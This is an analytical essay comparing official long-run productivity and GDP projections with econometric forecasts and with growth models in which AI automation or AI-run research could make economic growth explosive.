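The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) projects GDP by multiplying projected hours of work by projected output per hour. Its July 2026 report is the first to split growth in output per hour into total factor productivity (TFP) growth and capital deepening. This split lets the OBR distinguish the direct effect of a new technology from the effect of the investment that follows.

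Output per hour grows by 1.0 percent a year at the end of the OBR's medium-term forecast in 2030-31. Over the next ten years the rate rises to 1.5 percent, where it stays. The average over the 50 years is 1.4 percent. The rise comes from several sources:

| Contribution to annual growth in output per hour | At the end of the medium-term forecast | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
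| Business capital per hour | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Government capital per hour | about 0.1 points | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Total, after rounding | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The OBR says the rise in TFP growth in the first row is consistent with the fading impact of Brexit and a growing effect from AI, but it doesn't say how much each contributes. If both raise growth and nothing else lowers it, AI accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of the increase.

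With its long-run rate of 1 percent, the baseline assumes that TFP growth will recover most of what it lost after the financial crisis. British TFP has grown by only about 0.2 percent a year since 2009, compared with about 1.3 percent in the decades before the crisis. The OBR justifies this assumption by arguing that whatever has held productivity back will persist for longer than it once thought, but won't be permanent. It also points to two centuries in which productivity almost always grew, although at very different speeds. Output per hour fell by about ¼ percent a year between 1761 and 1800 and rose by about 2½ percent a year between 1975 and 2007.

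To project total hours worked, the OBR takes the official population projection, in which the UK population peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s, and follows each generation as it enters and leaves the labour market. It assumes that unemployment stays just above 4 percent and average hours at about 32 a week. The share of people over 16 in work remains near 61 percent for thirty years, then falls to just over 58 percent by 2075 as the population ages. Participation doesn't respond to wages in this model. If machines could do most jobs, the assumptions about employment would probably prove wrong before the assumption about TFP did.

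GDP growth therefore rises and then falls. It averages about 1¾ percent a year in the 2030s, while productivity growth is speeding up, and drops to about 1¼ percent once the population begins to shrink in the 2050s.

The OBR makes no adjustment for how an older workforce might affect productivity, because the evidence is mixed. In a separate simulation, it gave the 2025 economy the age structure of 2075. Average hours worked fell by nearly 8 percent. Capital per worker rose by over a tenth, because older households own more assets. This offset part of the fall in hours, but GDP per person was still 5 percent lower.

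### The OBR's alternative scenarios

The OBR cites outside estimates in which AI adds from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It bases its high and low scenarios on past eras rather than on either end of this range.

In the higher-productivity scenario, TFP grows by about 1.3 percent a year, as it did before the financial crisis. Firms invest more in response, so output per hour grows about 0.4 percentage points faster than in the baseline, and GDP is almost 17 percent above the baseline by 2075-76. An economy growing 30 percent a year would expand by that much in about seven months.

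In the lower-productivity scenario, TFP growth falls to the 0.2 percent seen since 2009, and GDP ends up about 35 percent below the baseline. The optimistic scenario is much closer to the baseline, because baseline TFP growth is already near the rate in the better of the two eras.

The upper AI estimate, an extra 0.8 points a year, is outside the range of these scenarios and twice the boost in the higher-productivity case. If it lasted 45 years and the baseline didn't already include part of it, GDP would be more than 40 percent above the baseline. The boost might well last only a decade or two, in which case 17 percent could be about right. Still, the OBR cites this estimate in its own report, the estimate is far below explosive growth, and no published scenario shows its effect if it persisted.

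In a third scenario, births rise and deaths fall until they balance, and by 2075 the UK has about 9 million more people than in the baseline. GDP is only 6 percent higher, and GDP per person is 6 percent lower, because children take at least 16 years to reach the labour market and most of the people who live longer have already retired.

To illustrate such differences, the OBR calculates how much GDP per person grows over the expected lifetime of someone born in 1991. In the baseline it almost triples. In the higher-productivity scenario the gain is nearly as large as for someone born in 1961, and in the lower-productivity scenario it is as small as for someone born in 1901. The OBR chose these two comparison lifetimes because growth over each was ordinary by the standards of the past two centuries.

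### The Social Security Trustees and the EU Ageing Report

The trustees of the American Social Security funds make the longest projections. Their annual report covers 75 years, long enough to include the whole retirement of most people now starting work. The 2025 edition runs to 2099, almost as far as the climate scenarios.

The Trustees project the economy in some detail for about the first decade, then hold each variable at an "ultimate" rate for the rest of the period. In the 2025 report, the ultimate growth rate of output per hour across the whole economy is 1.63 percent a year. Productivity matters because workers fund the pension system through a tax on wages, which tend to rise with output per hour over the long run.

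The two alternatives are a low-cost one with productivity growth of 1.93 percent and a high-cost one with 1.33 percent, where "cost" means the cost of pensions relative to wages. Each alternative also changes birth rates, life expectancy and other assumptions in ways that push this cost in the same direction, so the results don't isolate the effect of productivity.

These narrow differences compound over 75 years. Output per hour rises about 3.4-fold in the central case (1.63 percent a year), 4.2-fold in the fast case (1.93 percent) and 2.7-fold in the slow case (1.33 percent). The fast case ends about 25 percent above the central one, a gain that growth of 30 percent a year would produce in ten months.

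The European Commission and the member states publish the EU Ageing Report every three years to estimate what ageing will cost. The 2024 edition projects to 2070. It assumes that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) converges to 0.8 percent a year in every country, down from 1 percent in the 2021 edition, with poorer members growing faster until they converge. The Commission gives labour an exponent of 0.65 in its production function, so with TFP growth of 0.8 percent, output per hour grows about 1.2 percent a year in the long run. Its sensitivity tests raise or lower the long-run TFP growth rate by 0.2 percentage points.

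Neither the Trustees nor the Commission gives AI a separate figure, so any effect it has must already be included in the single long-run growth rate. Because both bodies base that rate largely on past growth, they in effect treat AI mostly as the latest in a series of technologies that have kept productivity rising at its usual pace.

### The four projections compared

| Projection | Horizon | Central productivity assumption | High and low variants | Treatment of AI |
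|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2026 | 30 years, to 2056 | TFP in nonfarm business grows 1.1% a year | TFP growth 0.5 points higher or lower (2025 edition) | Adds 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the coming decade; no published figure after that |
| OBR, 2026 | 50 years, to 2075-76 | TFP grows 1.0% a year in the long run; output per hour averages 1.4% | TFP growth of 1.3% or 0.2% | Part of the rise in TFP growth from 0.8% to 1.0%; cites estimates of under 0.2 to 0.8 points |
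| Social Security Trustees, 2025 | 75 years, to 2099 | Output per hour grows 1.63% a year | 1.93% or 1.33%, combined with other changes | No separate figure |
| EU Ageing Report, 2024 | To 2070 | TFP growth converges to 0.8% a year | TFP growth 0.2 points higher or lower | No separate figure |

The central assumptions use different measures, so the numbers in the third column are not directly comparable. CBO's 1.1 percent covers only the nonfarm business sector and is equivalent to about 0.8 percent for the whole economy, the same as the EU rate. The OBR's 1.0 percent is therefore the most optimistic of the three TFP assumptions, although Britain has had one of the weakest recent productivity records. CBO also measures productivity per worker, while the other three measure it per hour.

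Once these differences are allowed for, long-run productivity growth is between about 1.2 and 1.6 percent a year in all four projections. From the same starting level, fifty years of growth at the higher rate would leave an economy about 22 percent more productive than growth at the lower rate. That gap is large for a finance ministry, and some of it reflects real differences between the countries.

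The high variants are also close together. Growth in output per hour or per worker reaches about 1.9 percent a year in CBO's faster case and the Trustees' low-cost case, 1.8 percent in the OBR's high variant and about 1.5 percent in the EU's. The American and British variants are all below their own country's post-war growth. American output per worker grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, and Britain's post-war growth was faster still.

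## How the choice of historical data shapes a long-run forecast

Budget forecasters take their growth rates from the recent past, and the OBR bases its high and low variants on two eras of British history. A different period would give a different forecast. Statisticians who fit a model to the last century get world growth per person of about 2 percent a year, with almost no chance of 10 percent. Researchers who fit a model to the last 12,000 years can get accelerating growth that becomes explosive within a few decades. Much of the dispute is therefore about which period is the better guide.

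### Forecasts from the last century

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, used data on income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They smoothed out recessions and other fluctuations shorter than about 15 years. They modeled the logarithm of each country's income per person as the sum of a global factor and the country's own distance from it. The global factor closely follows average income in the OECD countries. Poorer countries tend to catch up in this model, but a typical gap takes more than two centuries to halve.

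The world forecast depends mostly on how fast the global factor grows. Its trend rate can stay high or low for decades, but Müller and colleagues assume that it eventually returns to a fixed average. They assume that half of any excess disappears within 50 to 150 years. For the next 100 years, their model gives a median of 2.0 percent annual growth in world income per person and a two-thirds chance of a rate between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. Welch's range was much narrower, mainly because the trend in his model couldn't change.

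The width of the range depends on how far the trend can move, and 118 years of data contain almost no information about that. Müller and colleagues therefore had to start from an assumption, which the data hardly changed. When they assumed the trend could move 50 percent further, the two-thirds range widened to between 0.7 and 3.1 percent.

Under the model's standard assumption, trend growth averages 1.9 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Trend growth of 10 percent would be about seven standard deviations above the average, and 30 percent would be about 25. The model effectively rules out both, partly because no such growth occurred in the last century and partly because the assumption caps the standard deviation at 2 percentage points.

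Müller and colleagues also tested the method from earlier starting dates. The forecast from 1977 was too optimistic about individual countries. Over the next 20 years, 57 percent of them ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted distribution relative to the global factor, when only 25 percent should have. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did much better. The test is less informative about world growth, because there is only one world growth series to test against and the forecast periods overlap.

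*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combines a statistical method with a survey of economists. Its median estimate for annual growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is normal, these figures imply a 95 percent chance that growth will average between about zero and 4.3 percent.

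The survey asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average growth for the world and its major regions, according to Christensen's (2015) slides on its design. Davidson reports that every respondent gave at least a 90 percent chance to average growth below 5 percent, but he doubts that this is strong evidence. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey showed them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier acceleration or advanced AI. It also didn't ask about outcomes they considered less than 10 percent likely.

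The survey also asked only about average growth over 90 years, which can hide an explosive decade. One decade at 30 percent and eighty years at 2 percent average about 4.8 percent, so a respondent who expected such a decade could still have answered below 5 percent. Respondents probably didn't expect one, since their central estimates were close to 2 percent. On a normal curve with the published median and standard deviation, the chance of an average of 4.8 percent or more is below 1 percent.

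### The projections behind the social cost of carbon

Estimating the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, requires growth projections for about 300 years because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) produced such projections for the research institute Resources for the Future in *The Social Cost of Carbon* by combining the Müller model with a new survey. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* later used these projections in place of the five scenarios that the US government had used since 2010.

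Researchers interviewed ten economists for about two hours each in 2019 and 2020. Each economist gave five percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, for income per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The researchers also asked 11 questions with known answers, so that they could give more weight to economists who judged their own uncertainty well. Most of the economists expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. In the combined results, the 1st and 99th percentiles of long-run growth were −0.6 and 4.4 percent a year.

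This panel was almost certainly aware of AI. It included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, who had all written about the economics of AI, and panel members named rapid technological progress more often than anything else as the main cause of high growth. But they answered before the recent advances in AI.

Rennert and colleagues then changed the probabilities of the Müller model's 2,000 simulated futures to match a blend of the model and the survey. The survey's weight in the blend rises from zero in 2030 to about 41 percent in 2100 and 100 percent from 2200 onward. The resulting median growth in world income per person is slightly above that of SSP3, the slowest-growing of the five climate pathways.

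Rennert and colleagues also cut off the extremes, capping growth in each country at the fastest rate that any country had sustained over the same number of years, or at 5.1 percent a year if that was higher. Over 50 years the record is 7.0 percent a year, set by Equatorial Guinea between 1958 and 2008. The caps changed fewer than 1 percent of the values in each tail. Rennert and colleagues point out that growth of 5 percent a year until 2300 would bring average world income to more than $10 billion per person. They attribute such paths to the mathematical form of the model and say there is little support for them in the data. They also excluded one economist's answers, which allowed for the end of civilisation.

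These choices were reasonable for an analysis of carbon policy, but they make the projections weak evidence against explosive growth. A country that grew 30 percent a year for one decade and 2 percent a year for four decades would average about 7.1 percent over the fifty years, just above the cap. A rule set in 1800 that limited world growth to rates already seen would have excluded the growth rates of most of the twentieth century.

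### Models of the last 10,000 years

In his 1993 article *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration of world growth. He assumed that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone else can use it, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Following Thomas Malthus, he also assumed that better technology didn't make people richer for long, because the population grew until income fell back to subsistence level. The larger population then had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people.

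Under these assumptions, a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which Kremer found was roughly true for most of history. He also looked for evidence that didn't depend on ancient growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people means faster progress, the larger regions should have been ahead when Europeans reached the others after 1500, and broadly they were. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that could be farmed, which could explain some of the gap.

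Growth of this kind follows the equation that Erdil and Besiroglu use, with the exponent c written as 1 + B:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Here s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B. When B is zero, the economy grows at the steady rate s. When B is negative, growth slows as output rises, and when B is positive, growth accelerates. Kremer's assumptions imply that B is 1 as long as income per person stays at subsistence level.

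Moving the terms in Y to one side and integrating gives, for any B other than zero,

Y^(−B) = Y0^(−B) − sBt

where Y0 is output at the start. If B is positive, the right-hand side falls by the same amount every year and eventually reaches zero. Y^(−B) can only be zero if Y is infinite, so output becomes infinite at time

t* = 1 / (sB Y0^B)

The initial growth rate is sY0^B, so t* equals 1 divided by the product of B and that rate. The table applies this formula to an economy that starts at 3 percent growth.

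| B | Years until growth reaches 30% | Increase in output by then | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10-fold | 33 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 100-fold | 67 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 10,000-fold | 133 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 10 billion-fold | 333 |
| 0 | never | – | never |

Any positive value of B eventually leads to explosive growth, but this can take so long that the result has no practical meaning. With B at 0.1, doubling the size of the economy raises growth only from 3 to 3.2 percent, a change that statisticians would struggle to detect in a century of data.

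Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this type, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Because of the shocks, the model gives a range of possible dates for infinite output, which Roodman calls an explosion. In the model, an explosion is practically certain given the level of output in 2019, and the median date is 2047. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports a 50 percent chance that growth reaches 30 percent by 2043. A later version of Roodman's paper, Roodman (2026), still gives 2047 as the median date for an explosion.

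Roodman calls this result implausible but doesn't think that invalidates the method. Output no longer becomes infinite if the model also determines how natural resources change over time, but he finds that an explosion can then lead to a collapse. In a July 2020 draft, he takes the good fit to past data more as a sign that the human system is unstable than as a sign that growth is bound to rise.

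### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The same history could also consist of long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden jumps in the growth rate. Hanson (2000) examined this possibility using estimates of world output that go back two million years. He first considered models of gradual acceleration, then a sequence of "growth modes", each with its own constant rate.

Hanson identified three modes of economic growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each increased world output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as a weak indication that another mode could begin within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days. The timing can be roughly reconstructed from the fact that a 300-fold increase takes about 190 years at 3 percent growth. If industrial growth reached full speed around 1900, the next mode would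 be due towards the end of this century.

Hanson's account fits the recent past better than a smooth curve does, because it implies steady growth within a single mode, and growth has been steady since 1900. But his forecast relies on only two earlier transitions and gives no reason why a third should happen. Data from the current mode would not show that one was coming.

### Weak points in the long-run case

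Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers reconstruct it largely from population estimates, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Some of these estimates rest on very little evidence. Hanson, for example, replaced an existing series' figures for the period before 10,000 BCE because they came from forty-year-old speculation.

Growth in the distant past was so slow that errors in estimates of output have a large effect on the estimated growth rate. If output in 5000 BCE was half the usual estimate, average growth over the next 5,000 years was about 0.014 percentage points a year higher than researchers think. That is almost half of the estimated growth rate at the time, 0.03 percent.

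Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions his model predicts. This fit may be too close, since only about a fifth of the observations would fall in that band if the model had the right amount of randomness. One possible reason is that reconstructed data are smoother than the real history, because researchers have to fill long gaps between scattered figures.

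The evidence for acceleration doesn't depend entirely on ancient data, however. Davidson points out that growth has risen considerably even over the past 300 years, both for the world and for income per person in the leading countries. This shows that growth rates can change a great deal. But most of the rise occurred in a single episode, the Industrial Revolution, which isn't enough to establish whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps, or whether it will accelerate again.

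Recent growth is a more serious problem for the smooth curve. In the basic equation, without random shocks, the growth rate at any date is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before output becomes infinite. If that happens in 2047, the estimated growth rates of 0.03 percent in 5000 BCE and 0.3 percent in 1400 both imply that B is about 0.5. With that value, the curve gives growth of 1.4 percent in 1900, 2.3 percent in 1960 and 9.5 percent in 2026.

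Actual world growth passed 3 percent shortly after 1900 and is no higher than about 3 percent now, so it was above the curve in the early twentieth century and has since fallen far below it. If the curve instead starts from 3 percent growth in 2026, with B still at 0.5, growth doesn't reach 30 percent until about 2086. Roodman's model doesn't make this correction, because its forecast depends on the level of output, not on its recent growth rate. Roodman acknowledges that the model doesn't reproduce the stable growth of recent decades well, and suggests that a model with several variables might do better.

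In the data used by Müller and colleagues, growth in income per person in the rich countries of the OECD slowed from 2.9 percent a year in 1961 to 1990 to 1.4 percent in 1991 to 2017. Growth in the other countries rose from 2.1 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if they were catching up.

The longer record of the leading economies doesn't show acceleration either. In the United States, 150 years of growth at about 2 percent raised income per person nearly 20-fold. With B at 0.5, a 20-fold increase in output should have made growth more than four times as fast. Davidson notes that the constant trend is less striking in other regions near the frontier, but none of them has accelerated anywhere near as much as the curve implies.

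### Why the acceleration stopped

The most convincing explanation is that people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Women in a typical pre-industrial country had four to eight children. In the United States, the average fell from about 7 in 1800 to 1.74 in 1976 and has changed little since, as Rennert and colleagues describe. Other countries followed a similar path, usually after they began to industrialise.

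This broke the loop that Kremer described. Higher output still paid for more machines and research, but it no longer led to more people. Davidson dates the break to around 1880 and argues that capital and technology couldn't make growth accelerate without a growing supply of labour to match. Growth settled at a steady rate, as the number of researchers kept rising but new ideas became harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly link the end of acceleration in the mid-twentieth century to slower population growth in middle- and high-income countries.

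The explanation strengthens the theory behind the long-run models, because the theory can now account for both the acceleration and its end. But it also weakens the case for extending the curve. A reader commenting on the forum page for *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account of his work for a general audience, objects that the explosion is a simple mathematical consequence of assuming that innovative effort grows with population and drives growth. The model can show that this assumption fits most of history but not that it still holds, and the fall in births is good evidence that it doesn't.

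If nothing replaces population growth, the same theory predicts a slowdown. In the median projection by Rennert and colleagues, world population peaks at slightly over 10 billion late this century and falls to 7.5 billion by 2300. The number of researchers would then probably grow more slowly too, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible alongside explosive growth.

### Which past to extrapolate

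Proponents of explosive growth reply that AI could restore the link between output and the size of the workforce. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, higher output would pay for more of these systems, much as it once fed more people. Davidson argues that growth should then be expected to accelerate again.

This reply makes the long record relevant only if AI can do the work that people do. The record is evidence about what happens when the supply of labour rises with output, not about whether or when AI will be able to do that work. Roodman's median of 2047 is therefore not a forecast of progress in AI. Davidson's argument could be right even if explosive growth has not begun by 2047, and an AI boom in the 2040s would do little to confirm Roodman's curve.

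The record of the last century also reflects a world in which people did most of the work and rising incomes didn't increase the population. If those conditions continue, the range from Müller and colleagues is a sensible starting point, with some allowance for its dependence on their assumptions. Otherwise, the range could be far too narrow, and more data from the same century wouldn't reveal the problem.

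Based on the two trends alone, Davidson would rely more on the recent one for near-term forecasts, because its data are newer and better, and increasingly on the long one for more distant forecasts. That seems reasonable for someone with no view about what caused the trends, but time alone doesn't restore the old feedback. Growth of about 2 percent per person or less would be unsurprising if people still do most of the work in 2100. But if machines could do all of it by 2040, the last century would be a poor guide even to the next twenty years.

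## How AI could produce explosive growth in economic models

World growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restore this kind of feedback in two ways. If machines can do the work that people do, the economy can use extra output to expand its workforce by building more machines (the automation feedback). If AI can also do research, the economy can use extra output to do more research, which speeds up technological progress (the research feedback). The models behind official projections include neither feedback.

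Davidson finds that changing one assumption in standard models of the steady growth since 1900, so that capital can replace labour very effectively, typically makes growth explosive.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Let s be the share of output that an economy invests and d the share of its capital that wears out each year. Capital then changes by sY − dK a year, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

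g = s(Y/K) − d

This formula holds in any economy, but it doesn't determine long-run growth today. Extra capital without extra workers adds less and less output, so Y/K falls until capital grows only as fast as labour and technology allow. Under full automation, K includes the machines that have replaced the workers. Doubling K then doubles every input to production (ignoring land), so Y/K stays constant and output also grows at the rate g, even without new technology.

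With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth of 30 percent requires annual output of 1.4 times the capital stock. The ratio today is roughly a third. For the United States in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu put output at about $20 trillion and capital at $70 trillion. At a ratio of a third, growth would be 3.3 percent, about the current world rate. Even if people invested half of output, growth would reach only about 12 percent. Accumulation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. With saving at 25 percent, capital would also have to become about four times as productive.

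Cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use the standard production function but let firms add labour by buying computers. They assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain. At the hardware prices they use, a computer that replaces an average American worker costs about $15,000. Growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers and the rest into other capital, and annual output is then about 1.5 times the total capital stock.

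The table applies their equation to other costs, again with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

| Cost of one AI worker | Annual output per dollar of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $7.50 | about 180% |
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 33% |
| $37,500 | $0.80 | 15% |
| $115,000 | $0.36 | 4% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 2.5% |

The result is very sensitive to the cost per worker. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power, which Erdil and Besiroglu also mention, raises the cost to $150,000 and leaves growth about where it is now. Adding a robot body at $100,000, roughly the price they give for an industrial welding robot, has the same effect on growth. The $15,000 figure also looks too low given their own inputs. It appears to be the cost of a year's computing, but the equation needs the price of the machine. Their chip costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of electricity over three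 years and does the work of 1.6 brains, which comes to $37,500 per worker. Computers also depreciate faster than 5 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with 30 percent depreciation, the saving rate would have to be about 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, which would make it ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. AI software might also become more efficient than the brain.

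A harder problem is that the AI workers would have very little equipment. If each AI worker costs $15,000, the best split of investment leaves each one with about $6,400 of buildings and machinery, compared with about $390,000 for an American worker today. The equation assumes that extra workers can make up for missing equipment fairly easily. It sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1, while the estimates in a survey that Erdil and Besiroglu cite range from 0.45 to 0.87. If those estimates are right, workers with a sixtieth of the usual equipment would produce much less than the table implies. Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse the calculation, because of its many simplifications.

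Firms might buy machines that can do everything a worker does long before the machines were cheap enough for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out when such a machine becomes worth building. At current American levels of capital per worker, it is worth building at any price below about $900,000. That threshold rises with capital per worker and wages, so they expect full automation eventually if such machines are possible at any price. This is a good argument that automation will come at some point, but it doesn't help much in judging whether growth will reach 30 percent this century.

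### How technology and land change the result

If technology also improves, Y/K rises and growth speeds up from year to year. Trammell and Korinek call this superexponential growth, but the acceleration can be slow. If full automation arrived with Y/K still at a third and TFP grew by 1 percent a year, the OBR's long-run assumption, growth would start at 3.3 percent and take about 140 years to reach 30 percent.

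Land and natural resources hold growth back further, because investment can't increase them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to land and natural resources at no more than about 5 percent. With a share of 5 percent, long-run growth under full automation is 20 times TFP growth. If TFP grows 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent without automation. That is still below the threshold for explosive growth, and starting from today's ratio of output to capital, growth would take more than a century to get even halfway to that rate.

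Full automation also doesn't require machines to be perfect copies of workers. In many models, the outcome depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above or below 1. Suppose an economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour and capital gets 100 times as much capital, and the two inputs have equal weight. If the elasticity is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no amount of capital can more than double it. If the elasticity is 2, output rises about 30-fold and keeps rising with more capital. The budget offices' production function has an elasticity of exactly 1, which allows output to rise without limit but ever more slowly.

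### Automating one task at a time

In practice, machines take over some tasks before others. Aghion, Jones and Jones model this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where production consists of many essential tasks. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. When firms automate half of the tasks people still do, twice as many people are available for each one left. Automation therefore makes labour more productive as long as capital is plentiful.

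If firms automate a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, growth is steady. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year raises output by about 2 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would require automating about 12 percent of them a year, and after a decade people would do about a quarter of the tasks they did at the start. Capital would also have to grow by 30 percent a year, so the formula for accumulation still applies. If some essential tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows.

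Korinek and Suh (2024) study scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. They fit a similar model to economic data and let automation reach every task within a finite time. As Trammell and Korinek describe the results, machines and people can become interchangeable before then if automation outpaces investment. There is then too little capital for machines to do every task they could, so people still do some of them. From that point, the economy grows as it would under full automation. Wages rise, then fall and stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise robust but think the later fall depends on details of the model that existing data can't settle.

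Even incomplete automation could cause a temporary burst of growth. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 100-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Growth would average slightly over 30 percent a year if this increase took 17 years, but only 12 percent if it took 40. The example assumes practically unlimited machine labour for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so chip production would have to expand enormously first.

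### When AI does the research

Models of research usually contain an equation for how new ideas add to technology:

dA/dt = c A^f R^l

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent l measures how much extra research adds at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent f measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is high if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and low or negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

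Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, c A^(f−1) R^l. If f is below 1, a fixed amount of research produces slower and slower growth. For technology to grow steadily, research has to keep growing, and technology then grows at l / (1 − f) times the growth rate of research. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research. Both reviews use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) of about 0.32 for the US economy. At that value, doubling research would eventually raise technology by only about 25 percent.

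If AI does the research, however, the amount of research can grow with output. Suppose that a constant share of output pays for research and that production follows Y = A K^b, where K includes everything that investment can increase. The exponent b measures how strongly output responds to it. If capital keeps pace with output, both are proportional to A^(1/(1−b)). Replacing R with output in the idea equation then gives

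growth of A ∝ A^(f − 1 + l/(1−b))

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is positive. This is the same as the condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive:

r + b > 1

(If b is 1, capital can grow without any help from technology, and any positive r is enough.)

With r at 0.32, b must exceed 0.68. In today's economy, investment can increase capital but not labour, so b is only about 0.3 to 0.4. Under full automation it is close to 1, or 0.95 if land and resources have a share of 5 percent. Existing estimates easily satisfy the condition if machines can do all the work, but not if they can do only the research. In that second case, Trammell and Korinek find that automation raises the long-run growth of technology from a third to a half of the population growth rate, a very small gain in absolute terms.

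The condition doesn't say how fast growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation also gives the exponent B from the previous section, which measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy:

B = (r + b − 1) / (b + 1/(1 − f))

With l and b both at 1 and r at 0.32, B is about 0.24. An economy growing at 3 percent would take more than 120 years to reach 30 percent growth. It would take about 28 years if growth started at 10 percent and about 14 years if it started at 15 percent. If full automation arrived in 2050, growth would have to jump immediately to about 6.5 percent to reach 30 percent by 2100. The research feedback can therefore turn fast growth into explosive growth within decades, but only if growth is high enough at the start, which depends largely on how cheap the AI workers are.

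### Could automating research be enough on its own?

The estimate of 0.32 comes from research by people, and AI researchers might do better. Trammell and Korinek point out that a bigger research budget now pays for more separate brains, which exchange information slowly, whereas AI developers could also build larger systems. Research has also drawn in less able people as it has expanded. A study that Trammell and Korinek cite puts r at about 0.6 without this effect, which developers could avoid by running many copies of the best model.

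Returns are also much higher in the fields that matter most for AI. Trammell and Korinek derive an r of about 5 for semiconductors, because chips have improved about five times as fast as the number of researchers has grown. For software, they cite a review by Eth and Davidson (2025), in which the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which implies an r above 1. If AI systems did this research themselves, better software would amount to more researchers, who would improve the software again. The number of effective researchers could then grow explosively even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

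The number of virtual researchers could also start out large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software matched the brain's efficiency. The combined computing capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months.

Progress in chips and software may not carry over to the rest of the economy. The estimates leave out what these industries have learned from other industries. Many improvements also depend on experience, and people in a factory or hospital gain experience only as fast as it operates. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so more researchers wouldn't speed them up much.

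In another family of models, the need for innovation to be profitable can prevent explosive growth. A company that develops a better product earns money from it only until someone develops a better one. If innovations came ever faster, each would be profitable for a shorter time, and investors would stop funding them. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which automating part of the research process slows growth. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider the effect of automating research much less certain than that of automating production. They also note that the distinction might not last, because AI that does research could speed up the development of machines that do all other work.

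### The GATE simulations

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built the GATE model to simulate the transition to full automation. Investment in GATE pays for more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which increase the number of digital workers and let AI perform more tasks. Total factor productivity doesn't grow in the model, so economic growth accelerates mainly because of the automation feedback and progress in AI itself.

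*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and that explosive growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent. These results assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6.

Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will never get past 30 percent of tasks, and that people can't move from automated tasks to others. Under all three assumptions, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation.

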